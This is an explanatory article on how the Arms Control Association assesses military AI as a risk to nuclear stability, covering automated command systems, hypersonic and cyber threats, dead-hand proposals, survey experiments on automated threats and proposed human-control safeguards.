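# How the Arms Control Association frames AI risk: military AI and nuclear stability

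## What is the Arms Control Association, and what does it mean by danger from AI?

The Arms Control Association (ACA) is a nonpartisan membership organisation in Washington, D.C., that works for limits on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Since the late 2010s it has treated artificial intelligence mainly as a military technology. Armed forces are building AI into weapons, sensors and command systems, and the association's chief fear is that those systems could turn a crisis or a conventional war into a nuclear one. Michael Klare, its senior visiting fellow, set out that view at length in *Assessing the Dangers* (2023).

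The Arms Control Association began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and became independent the next year. Many of its founders had worked on the first nuclear treaties, according to the association's *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*. William Foster, the first board chair, had run the US government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and helped negotiate the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty. Gerard Smith, the next chair, was the chief negotiator of the 1972 agreements on strategic arms and missile defences. The association says its purpose is to promote public understanding of, and support for, effective arms control. It does this through briefings, reports and a monthly journal, called *Arms Control Today* since 1974.

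Daryl Kimball has led the association as executive director since 2001. In *Honoring 25 Years on the Arms Control Front Lines*, board chairman Thomas Countryman (2026) credits him with helping to win a 1992 congressional resolution for a moratorium on nuclear testing. Kimball then ran a coalition of 17 organisations that pressed for a treaty banning all tests. Klare taught peace and world security studies at five Massachusetts institutions from 1985 to 2018, and the biography in the Arms Control Association's *Michael Klare* lists him as secretary of the board and a visiting fellow on emerging technologies.

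### Why a frightened state may fire first

Klare judges each new technology by its effect on "strategic stability". Experts have not agreed on a formal definition, but Klare takes the term to mean that no nuclear-armed state has a reason to use its nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He draws on the reasoning of Christopher Chyba, a Princeton professor, that even when two such states are fighting a conventional war, each holds back its nuclear weapons because it knows that using them would bring devastating retaliation.

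That restraint depends on each side's confidence that enough of its own weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. Much of that confidence comes from submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard for an enemy to find. Without it, a government that sees signs of an incoming strike can either wait for better information and perhaps lose the means to retaliate, or fire at once on evidence that may be false. The more vulnerable its forces are, the stronger its incentive to fire. Its adversary can follow the same reasoning and so has a motive to strike first, even if neither government wants a nuclear war.

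AI could weaken that confidence directly. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes surveillance systems that can track mobile launchers and submerged submarines, and argues that a state whose forces could be found would have more reason to act pre-emptively. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, puts more weight on the risk that a state misreads a conventional attack. If an attacker destroyed radars and command centres to win a conventional battle, the other side could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike and launch its own missiles before they were destroyed.

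Such a misreading is plausible because of how states build their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2), which in US doctrine is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that make this possible by carrying warnings up to leaders and orders down to the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. To save money and for convenience, the major powers also run their conventional forces through some of the same early-warning and communications links, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls "entanglement". A state that jams or bombs an entangled link to blind its enemy's conventional forces may blind the nuclear forces too, and the enemy cannot easily tell which of the two was the target.

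Governments have so far responded to these worries mostly with the "human in the loop" principle, under which a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it for nuclear launches in a nonbinding agreement in November 2024. For weapons in general, the Pentagon was already moving from a human "in" the loop to a human "on" the loop by 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), partly because some responses, such as those in cyber operations, cannot wait for a person. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, still found no shared understanding of either phrase and describes this as an obstacle to setting norms. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient.

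### How the 2023 report came about

*Assessing the Dangers* began as articles in "Arms Control Tomorrow", a series Kimball conceived for *Arms Control Today*. Klare wrote the articles, which became the report's six chapters. The first, an overview of emerging technologies, appeared in December 2018. Articles on autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberattack followed in March, June and November 2019, one on automated nuclear command in April 2020, and one on a strategy for controlling all of these in December 2020. Klare revised them for the report, published in February 2023, and added material on the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's budget request for that year. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, and the Samuel Rubin Foundation supported the work.

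The preface opens at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference at Georgetown University, which CSET's *U.S. Will Suffer Without Wiser AI Investment* (2019) dates to 25 September 2019. Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had just spoken for half an hour on the military benefits of AI. Klare asked from the audience whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command-and-control systems. Shanahan replied that nobody was a stronger proponent of using AI in the Defense Department, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". He said the technology was immature and the military would need a lot of time to test it.

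Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported the same 2019 remarks that day, so the exchange does not rest on Klare's memory. It also reported that Shanahan, who shared Klare's worry about nuclear command, flatly rejected a recent proposal for an American "dead hand", a system that would order a nuclear launch automatically if an attack had wiped out the leadership. The preface omits this, along with Shanahan's dislike of the term "arms control" for AI, which he called largely a commercial technology. He said he would rather begin with international rules and norms.

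Shanahan has since become an ACA contributor, writing for *Arms Control Today* in 2025 and speaking at an ACA event on 11 September 2026. In that talk, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan 2026), he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, more than from AI with direct authority over weapons.

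Klare saw the 2019 answer as an example of a split found throughout official writing on the subject, between eagerness to adopt AI quickly and deep underlying anxiety. His other example is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House. The commission warned in 2021 that US forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. It also acknowledged that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. By Klare's count, four of the report's 756 pages covered steps to reduce that danger.

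Klare therefore calls his report a primer and says it aims "to balance the scales" by appraising the likely downsides, though he does not deny that some of the technologies may have military benefits. Its list of ways AI could cause a nuclear war can't establish whether AI makes nuclear war more likely overall, because the same technology might also prevent some false alarms. Shanahan lists possible gains, including better early warning, better tools for verifying treaties and safer warheads, but he too concludes that faster decisions and a smaller human role would probably do more harm than these gains would do good.

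### Four technologies and the rule that selected them

The report covers four kinds of system.

- **Autonomous weapons** are drones, ships, vehicles and other platforms that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Klare fears that they will fail to tell civilians from combatants. In a war between major powers, swarms of them could also destroy command centres or hunt down missile submarines, and so look like the start of a nuclear first strike.
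- **Hypersonic missiles** fly at more than five times the speed of sound, lower than intercontinental ballistic missiles, and can manoeuvre on the way. Many can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a government under attack has very little time to judge what is coming and may assume the worst.
- **Cyberweapons** could disable an enemy's warning and command networks. A state that detected the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was imminent, even if the intruder only meant to hamper its conventional forces.
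- **Automated command systems** sort sensor data and give commanders a menu of possible responses. Errors, hacking or deliberate deception could lead such a system to propose an extreme response to an ambiguous signal.

Klare says he chose these four because they could threaten strategic stability and human control, and because they are the closest to use in combat.

The report treats AI as one of several military technologies. Klare gives it particular attention because it plays a part in the design and use of the others, and he defines it as software that lets a machine monitor its surroundings and act on what it finds. The Pentagon budget he cites also lists AI alongside other technologies. For fiscal year 2023, the department requested $1.1 billion for "core AI" research, compared with $11.1 billion for cybersecurity, $4.7 billion for hypersonic missiles and $3.0 billion for uncrewed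 aircraft and vessels.

AI also matters more to some of the four technologies than to others. Autonomous weapons and automated command systems cannot exist without it. A hypersonic missile would endanger stability even without AI, because of its speed and the doubt about its warhead. AI becomes involved later, when commanders facing faster weapons turn to machines to help them keep up. Klare means much the same thing by a loss of human control. As combat grows faster and more complex, people have to rely on machines to manage it, which weakens their control over the fighting.

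Nearly every path to harm that Klare describes ends in nuclear war. The main exception is the chapter on autonomous weapons, where he discusses the moral objection to machines that kill and the duty under the laws of war to spare civilians. Otherwise he judges a technology by whether it could lead a government to use nuclear weapons that it would otherwise have held back. By that test, a crude program inside a warning network matters more than a highly capable one with no connection to weapons. Because he also requires a technology to be close to combat, his analysis tends to leave out AI systems that did not yet exist in 2023. He chose these limits for a report about military technology, and they don't show how he would rank the dangers outside them.

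Three months later, the association used a somewhat different rule to choose which technologies to cover. For *Arms Control Tomorrow*, Shannon Bugos (2023) drew on five workshops that the association held for former officials and for technical and policy experts, each with 12 to 20 participants. Bugos selected six capabilities that militaries had fielded or would field within about ten years, and that governments and civil society had already begun to discuss. The list adds anti-satellite weapons and drones, and gives military AI its own heading. In both reports, the outcome to avoid is a confrontation that escalates to nuclear use, which suggests that the association shares Klare's frame. However, the reports are not independent evidence of this, because Bugos helped Klare with his and Kimball reviewed both.

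### Who speaks for the association

Three bodies of writing are relevant to the association's views, and some are more authoritative than others. Its own positions appear in its reports and issue briefs, in Kimball's editorials, and in statements such as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech that Kimball (2026) prepared for an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy. Even these vary in authority. Klare writes in his preface of what "we at the Arms Control Association believe", while Bugos takes sole responsibility for the companion report and notes that its views are not necessarily those of the board or the members.

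Articles by outside authors in the journal are weaker evidence of the association's views. Arms Control Today (2026) carries a notice that opinions belong solely to their authors and that readers should not attribute them to the association, its board or its staff. Read literally, the notice also covers Kimball's editorials, but he is the association's executive director, so they are a fair guide to what its leadership thinks. Guest authors can differ from him even on matters of fact. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball wrote that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control.

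Klare also writes for other outlets, especially *The Nation*, a political magazine. Its author page, *Michael T. Klare*, lists him as defense correspondent and mentions his fellowship at the association. Those articles show how the association's main author on AI reasons when writing for general readers, but they do not commit the association to his views.

The journal's editorials and news stories are generally free to read, but many recent features are open only to subscribers, and membership includes a year's subscription. Non-members can read only a one-sentence summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November feature on putting human control of nuclear weapons into practice. The freely available material from the past few months therefore represents the views of Kimball and the news staff more than those of guest writers.

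## How could automated command and shorter decision time lead to nuclear war?

In chapter 5 of the 2023 Arms Control Association report, Klare argues that automation could help cause a nuclear war even if no government ever lets a machine launch a weapon. In his account, faster missiles and cyberattacks leave leaders less time between a warning and a decision, while a growing number of satellites, radars and aircraft send commanders more data than they can absorb. Armed forces therefore adopt AI to sort the data, and later to propose responses. People still make the final decision, but they choose from options that software has drawn up. The Pentagon also plans to connect these systems, which it is building for conventional war, to nuclear command. A mistake about a conventional battle could then reach a president as a sign of nuclear attack.

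The middle of this chain is well documented. US forces now use AI on a large scale to sort data and rank possible strikes, and senior commanders have said that conventional and nuclear command systems must overlap. The claim that decision time is shrinking holds much more for some targets than for others. The last step, in which an AI error shapes a nuclear decision, is still conjecture.

### How much time have new missiles taken away?

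The present US warning network dates from the Cold War and was designed mainly to detect bombers and intercontinental missiles. An intercontinental missile takes up to 30 minutes to arrive, and Klare says this time prevented catastrophe when the network raised false alarms. By contrast, he writes, hypersonic missiles aimed at radars and command centres may arrive in as little as five minutes.

The two figures describe different attacks, however. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 450 to 500 kilometres in five minutes, so an attacker has to fire it from nearby to hit a target in that time. An attacker could do this from land against a command post in eastern Europe or Taiwan, but would need a ship, submarine or aircraft near the coast to do it against Washington.

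Short missile flight times are not new either. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) puts the flight time of a submarine-launched ballistic missile at about 15 minutes, a threat the United States lived with through much of the Cold War. The paper also cites hypersonic gliders that travel at nearly 20 times the speed of sound. At that speed, a 10,000-kilometre flight would still last about 28 minutes, about as long as an intercontinental missile's. The glider's advantage is that it can disguise its target until the last seconds.

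Cyberattacks could also shorten decision time by cutting off the information that leaders need to judge a warning. They could also tempt the attacker to use nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a war-game study in which between 11% and 21% of groups with a cyber exploit, a ready means of breaking into an opponent's systems, chose a nuclear attack in one scenario. Klare worries more about how the victim of a cyberattack would react.

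### Which steps would automation squeeze?

The simple time budget in the table shows where time pressure would fall. The 30-minute and 5-minute flight times come from Klare's chapter. Every other duration is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Step | People do the work (assumed) | AI assesses and drafts options (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: sensors pick up the launch | 1 min | 1 min |
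| Assessment: officers judge whether it is real and what it is | 3 min | 15 sec |
| Consultation: the leader hears from advisers and sees the options | 5 min | 15 sec |
| Transmission: the order reaches the forces and they act | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total before any time to decide** | **12 min** | **4 min 30 sec** |
| Time left to decide, 30-minute flight | 18 min | 25 min 30 sec |
| Time left to decide, 5-minute flight | None (7 min too late) | 30 sec |

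If a missile's flight lasts five minutes, detection and transmission take four of them, leaving one minute for assessment, consultation and the decision. Automation could make a launch possible before impact, but it would do so by shortening assessment, when an officer might doubt the warning, and consultation, when an adviser might suggest waiting. If transmission took one minute instead of three, the leader would have two and a half minutes to decide, but assessment and consultation would still be shortened.

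In the 30-minute case, however, the same software gives the leader seven and a half extra minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar argument from researchers who think AI can be stabilising because better early warning could detect an attack sooner and more accurately, leaving more time for careful thought. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of their study, adds that faster data processing would help less against an adversary with a small arsenal, since there would be less data to process. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks AI could resolve conflicting signals faster but might also produce more false indications of attack. The case for longer decision time is therefore plausible for long flights, provided that the software is reliable and governments use the extra minutes to deliberate.

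The time budget also assumes that the leader must act before the missiles land. Lin points out that this depends on a country's forces. A country that gave up its silo-based missiles, for example, would have less reason to launch on warning. A short flight time is most dangerous when the missiles threaten weapons or a command network that a state believes it cannot do without.

### From sorting data to proposing strikes

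Klare's main evidence for the spread of automation is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the US armed services. Its first task was "data fusion", which means condensing many streams of sensor data into summaries that a commander can use. Klare expected the next step to be software that recommends responses. The Congressional Research Service also described a goal of having algorithms identify targets and then recommend the best weapon for each.

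In a September 2020 test of the Air Force's part of the project, AI-powered processors interpreted sensor data, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. Will Roper, who oversaw acquisition for the project, said the task would have been impossible by "human-to-human" means. Officials insisted that people would always decide whether to use lethal force, but Klare took the test as a sign that their role would keep shrinking. The test showed that machines could carry out the sequence quickly in a staged trial against a conventional target.

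JADC2 now includes allies and is called Combined JADC2, or CJADC2. Its progress has been uneven. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, found that after six years the services were still pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. In a later review, GAO recommended that the Army draw up a detailed schedule for fielding its own next-generation command system and estimate the system's total cost.

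The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, has progressed much faster and already does much of what Klare expected of JADC2. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven combines many data feeds (179 at US Central Command in 2024), and image-recognition models mark possible targets on the user's screen. An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a strike. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched a team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

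In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line. His memo also called for a plan to accelerate CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for fiscal year 2027. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled between January and September, to more than 100,000. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

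Klare's prediction that people would choose from machine-made options has therefore come true in conventional war. The published figures measure speed and volume but not how often users reject a target or a proposed strike, so it is hard to tell how much of a check the human choice provides. The opponent also had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test whether fast targeting would frighten a nuclear-armed state into firing first.

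### Where conventional and nuclear command meet

The Pentagon was already planning to rebuild its NC3 network when it started JADC2. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in January 2019 that the work would cost $77 billion over ten years. Asked in 2020 whether JADC2 would inform the new nuclear network, Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said yes. He said some nuclear elements would have to stay separate, but that "NC3 has to inform JADC2 and JADC2 has to inform NC3". Adm. Chas Richard, who led US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that the two systems "have to be overlapped to a great extent".

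*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) made integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) the fourth of its five lines of effort. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, still lists alignment with JADC2, now called CJADC2, among the demands on nuclear modernisation. He also quotes a 2025 statement in which Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to people.

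This is good evidence that the United States intends to entangle the two systems further. Klare also raises the possibility that data from a conventional battle could flow automatically into nuclear intelligence systems, change their assessment of the threat and raise the level of alert. However, two networks can share communications links without sharing AI-generated judgements, and Hyten did not say which parts would stay separate. Lin writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI.

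Entanglement could also raise nuclear risk even if nuclear command uses no AI. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons but also serve nuclear forces. Kimball makes a similar point about AI-guided attacks on nuclear-related sites, and says India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Kimball's account is right, the case shows that a state may take this risk and that escalation does not always follow.

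There is less evidence about other countries. Russia opened a national command centre in 2014 that collects data on threats and advises senior officers on nuclear and conventional responses. China's missile forces began automating their command system in the late 1990s, and by the early 2000s it could reportedly transmit orders and combine intelligence. Klare infers from these reports that both countries are moving in the same direction as the United States, but they don't show how far either country relies on AI to propose nuclear options.

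### How could an error reach a nuclear decision?

Besides hacking and deception, Klare describes several ways software can go wrong. Machine-learning systems can fail in ways nobody can explain, and they struggle with context. Troops moving towards a border may be preparing an attack or replacing another unit, and an analyst who knows the political situation may be able to tell which. Designers can't train a system on real nuclear wars, because the only wartime use of nuclear weapons was against Japan in 1945. Klare adds that leaders under stress may trust the machine over their own judgement, and that automated systems on opposing sides could push each other to escalate.

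Past false alarms give these worries some support. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report and correctly told his superiors that it was a computer error. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working US command computer, which then showed an attack. People had to look beyond the sensor data to discover the mistake. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data that a real attack would.

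Neither alarm involved modern AI, and in both cases people caught errors made by older technology or by other people. Klare's claim that machines are incapable of Petrov's doubts is too strong as a general rule, because engineers can design software to report uncertainty or wait for a second source. But it is a fair warning about a system whose confidence nobody has been able to test against a real attack.

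AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the opposing view, and it also lists the lack of data among the technical barriers to automated nuclear decisions, alongside legal and political limits. Klare fears that governments will adopt such tools before they are reliable. The disagreement is partly about whether military competition will outweigh governments' caution. The danger is credible, but there is no sound basis for putting a probability on it, and no public case yet exists in which AI advice distorted a nuclear decision.

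### Would a state automate the launch itself?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further than a list of options, proposing that the president decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, select an approved response and direct the forces to carry it out. This would remove consultation and the president's decision from the crisis, so a false alarm could lead directly to a launch.

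Lowther and McGiffin presented automated command as one of four ways to deal with shrinking decision time. The United States could instead build forces that would survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when it saw an attack coming, or threaten its adversaries with equally short warning to push them towards arms control. They acknowledged that AI was "no panacea" and said their main concern was the loss of time, whichever solution the country chose. They objected to relying on survivable forces because many Americans would die in the first strike. But an automated launch would not save people from missiles already in flight. Its advantage would have to come from deterring the attack, which more survivable forces could also do with less risk of a mistaken war.

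Shanahan rejected this plan at Georgetown in September 2019, saying "No. We do not." The same month, O’Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". In 2025, Lin wrote that no serious proposal had emerged to let a computer make the launch decision.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, the original "Dead Hand", was less automated than the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said the system has been improved and still works, and Klare cites Russian media reports that it uses some form of AI.

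Perimeter only weakly supports the fear that short warning times will drive states to automate. It responded to an explosion rather than a warning of attack, and a person still had to launch the missiles. Leaders who trusted it to guarantee retaliation would have had less reason to fire early on uncertain evidence. But it does show that a nuclear power was willing to delegate part of the launch process when it feared losing its leaders.

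Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different motive, the wish to make a nuclear threat believable. Attacking another nuclear power invites devastating retaliation, so the threatened government may assume the threat is a bluff. A leader who hands control of the launch to a computer gives up some of the ability to back down, which could make the threat more convincing.

They tested this idea in three British survey experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. One version of the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. The other two threatened at least one nuclear strike. In one of these, Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

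The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. On average, they put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the one Putin controlled. Participants also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher under automation. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the explicit statement that a computer or Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

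The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, and did not see automation as more likely to cause an accident. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure how a machine would behave, or may have thought backing down from one would be easier to justify.

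The mixed result among politicians, who are closer than the public to real decisions, suggests that the incentive to automate is limited. The scenario also made the threat unusually convincing, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. A real leader would have to persuade an enemy that the system existed and was switched on. The experiments identify a danger missing from Klare's chain, which is that a government might deliberately remove people from the decision in order to frighten an opponent. They do not measure whether automated launch systems would fail.

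## Why does the association say a human in the loop is not enough, and what would it add?

The Arms Control Association agrees that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it argues that this rule protects only the last step. AI could still make a government doubt that its forces would survive an attack, raise a false warning, or leave out a fact that would have changed the decision, and the person deciding might not know. The association therefore wants barriers between warning and launch systems, limits on AI in nuclear planning, and policies that give leaders more time. Nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in general terms but have said little in public about how they apply it.

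In 2023 Klare already feared that leaders would trust machine advice too much, but his main demand was that people keep ultimate control. He and Xiaodon Liang, a senior policy analyst at the association, went further in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024). They pointed out that people had historically checked the information from command systems and dealt with technical faults, as well as deciding on a launch. If software takes over the checking, a country can keep a human in the loop and still lose much of the protection that people used to provide.

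Shanahan's 2025 article in *Arms Control Today* focused on this. He considered automated launch authority well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe", and worried more about leaders having false confidence in the information before them. Shanahan wrote as a guest author, but Kimball, the association's director, made the same argument by quoting the warning in his July 2026 speech.

### Could AI find a country's hidden weapons?

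Klare and Liang describe how AI could weaken a state's confidence that its hidden weapons would survive an attack. A navy might place swarms of underwater drones in narrow sea passages to track missile submarines. But some of the sensors needed, such as laser ranging and magnetic detection, are still immature, so Klare and Liang expect mobile launchers on land to become vulnerable sooner. To find the launchers reliably, an attacker needs real-time surveillance and knowledge of the crews' routines. Drone swarms could collect images, and algorithms could combine them with radar, satellite and electronic data.

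The harm could begin before anyone attacks a nuclear power. If a country used autonomous swarms to destroy mobile launchers in a regional war, other countries that rely on such launchers might put more warheads on missiles they could launch on warning. This would feed an arms race and leave more weapons subject to a quick launch decision. In a crisis, surveillance drones deep inside a country's airspace could look like the start of an attack. If a drone accidentally damaged a launcher, the launcher's owner might mistake the accident for a deliberate strike.

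The 2026 war with Iran provides some evidence. AI Frontiers describes a contest in which Iranian forces tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could destroy them. The contest lasted months, which suggests that the search often succeeded but missed many weapons. A country attempting a disarming nuclear strike would have to find almost every launcher. Even so, partial success could frighten other governments, because they can't know how well an enemy is tracking their own forces.

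### How could a warning algorithm go wrong?

Engineers would have to train a warning algorithm largely on simulated attacks. Klare and Liang fear that it would become "overfitted", meaning that it would learn patterns in its training data that do not hold in the real world. For example, if every simulated surprise attack began with the loss of a certain communications link, the algorithm might learn to treat that loss as a sign of attack, although a storm or a conventional strike could also cause it. Engineers normally check for overfitting by testing the algorithm on data they have held back, but if those data come from the same simulator, the algorithm could pass the test and still fail in a crisis.

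Klare and Liang describe an algorithm that mistakes a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. They therefore think it is too early to rely on such software even to analyse patterns in early-warning data, a use many people consider only moderately risky.

An enemy could also cause errors on purpose by tampering with the training data, known as data poisoning. The victim might not discover this until the system failed, and even then might not know whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary fault. Klare and Liang also warn that the attacker may be too confident in its sabotage. A government that believes it has blinded its enemy's warning system may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and then find that the system still works.

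### Why would a leader believe a bad warning?

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, could turn a technical error into a political decision. Shanahan warns that an enemy could exploit this bias with a faked recording of a political or military leader, or with disinformation meant to distort the signs analysts watch for.

The evidence for this bias in nuclear command is thin. Klare quotes a 2018 study by RAND, a US research institute, which predicted that commanders would probably value an AI system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Neither Shanahan nor Kimball gives a measurement. In contrast, AI Frontiers reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", though a general opinion about AI does not show how a trained officer would act with a few minutes to assess a warning.

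In his September 2026 talk, Shanahan said that the most advanced models increase automation bias and also bring a more insidious risk, which he called "epistemic capture". Given his wider warning about what commanders believe, he seems to mean a deeper problem than trusting one bad recommendation. A commander who doubts a recommendation can check it against other information, but this helps little if AI has also selected and summarised that information.

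### How could errors spread from conventional systems?

Many of these summaries would come from outside nuclear command. Shanahan mentions image-recognition models, such as those in the Pentagon's Project Maven, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to help draft an assessment of an enemy's conventional forces. Other staff could then use it in nuclear planning without knowing that AI had contributed. Shanahan fears that small errors could grow as they pass through several connected models. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

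Klare and Liang describe a different risk, in the planning of a conventional attack. Military staff would normally check whether a limited strike might hit something the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces. An AI planning tool with poor code or incomplete data could give that danger too little weight and recommend the strike anyway. If the weapons used are also partly autonomous, the people supervising each system may assume that someone else has checked the risk of escalation.

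### Is this already happening?

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, and Michael Depp are less alarmed about the pace. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They report some progress, for example in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but say the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

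Their account casts doubt on the claim that the United States is rushing AI into nuclear command itself, but it is a weaker answer to Shanahan, who worries about indirect routes, including intelligence analysis. AI also appears to be in use closer to the nuclear forces. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. Correll's statement does not show that AI assesses warnings of attack or drafts nuclear options.

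AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a launch, because political leaders usually trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share that decision. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also need AI less for nuclear strikes, since most of the targets are large and chosen in advance.

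This is persuasive on launch authority, and Shanahan also thinks the bigger danger lies elsewhere. The AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and doubts that leaders would follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. However, it also warns that faked images have already misled heads of state, and that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. A president could reject every machine recommendation and still form a judgement from false information. The article and the association therefore disagree less about the danger than the article's title implies.

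### How have the association's remedies changed?

The last chapter of the 2023 report sets out a gradual strategy. Klare thought that no single treaty could cover so many technologies and that relations between the major powers were too poor for quick agreements. He therefore began with what seemed achievable:

- educating officials and the public about the risks
- informal meetings between experts from rival countries, later joined by former officials
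- steps that a state could take alone, such as separating its nuclear and conventional command systems
- official talks on strategic stability, which might start with a shared dictionary of terms
- nonbinding agreements and, as trust grew, treaties.

Klare's priorities for the treaties were to ban cyber and missile attacks on nuclear command systems, prevent drone swarms from attacking submarines and mobile missiles, and strictly limit decision-support systems. In the chapter on automated command, he also reported a proposal for automatic "tripwires" that would stop a conflict from escalating without human approval. Scharre had compared these to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices move too fast.

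By November 2024 the association had a more specific design. Klare and Liang called on nuclear powers to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person would have to carry information from one to the other. They called this a firebreak, a word the 2023 report had used for the gap between conventional and nuclear war. They also wanted the new US command network to keep the old one's layers of human oversight and avoid unnecessary software, and autonomous weapons to shut down if they lose radio contact with their controllers.

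Kimball asked for more in July 2026, and more urgently. He said that national policies and executive orders were inadequate because governments can change them. He said nuclear-armed states should commit to human control through coordinated action or a binding agreement, and keep AI warning tools physically disconnected from launch authority. They should not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war has begun. They should also regularly tell a standing group of government experts how they use AI in nuclear command.

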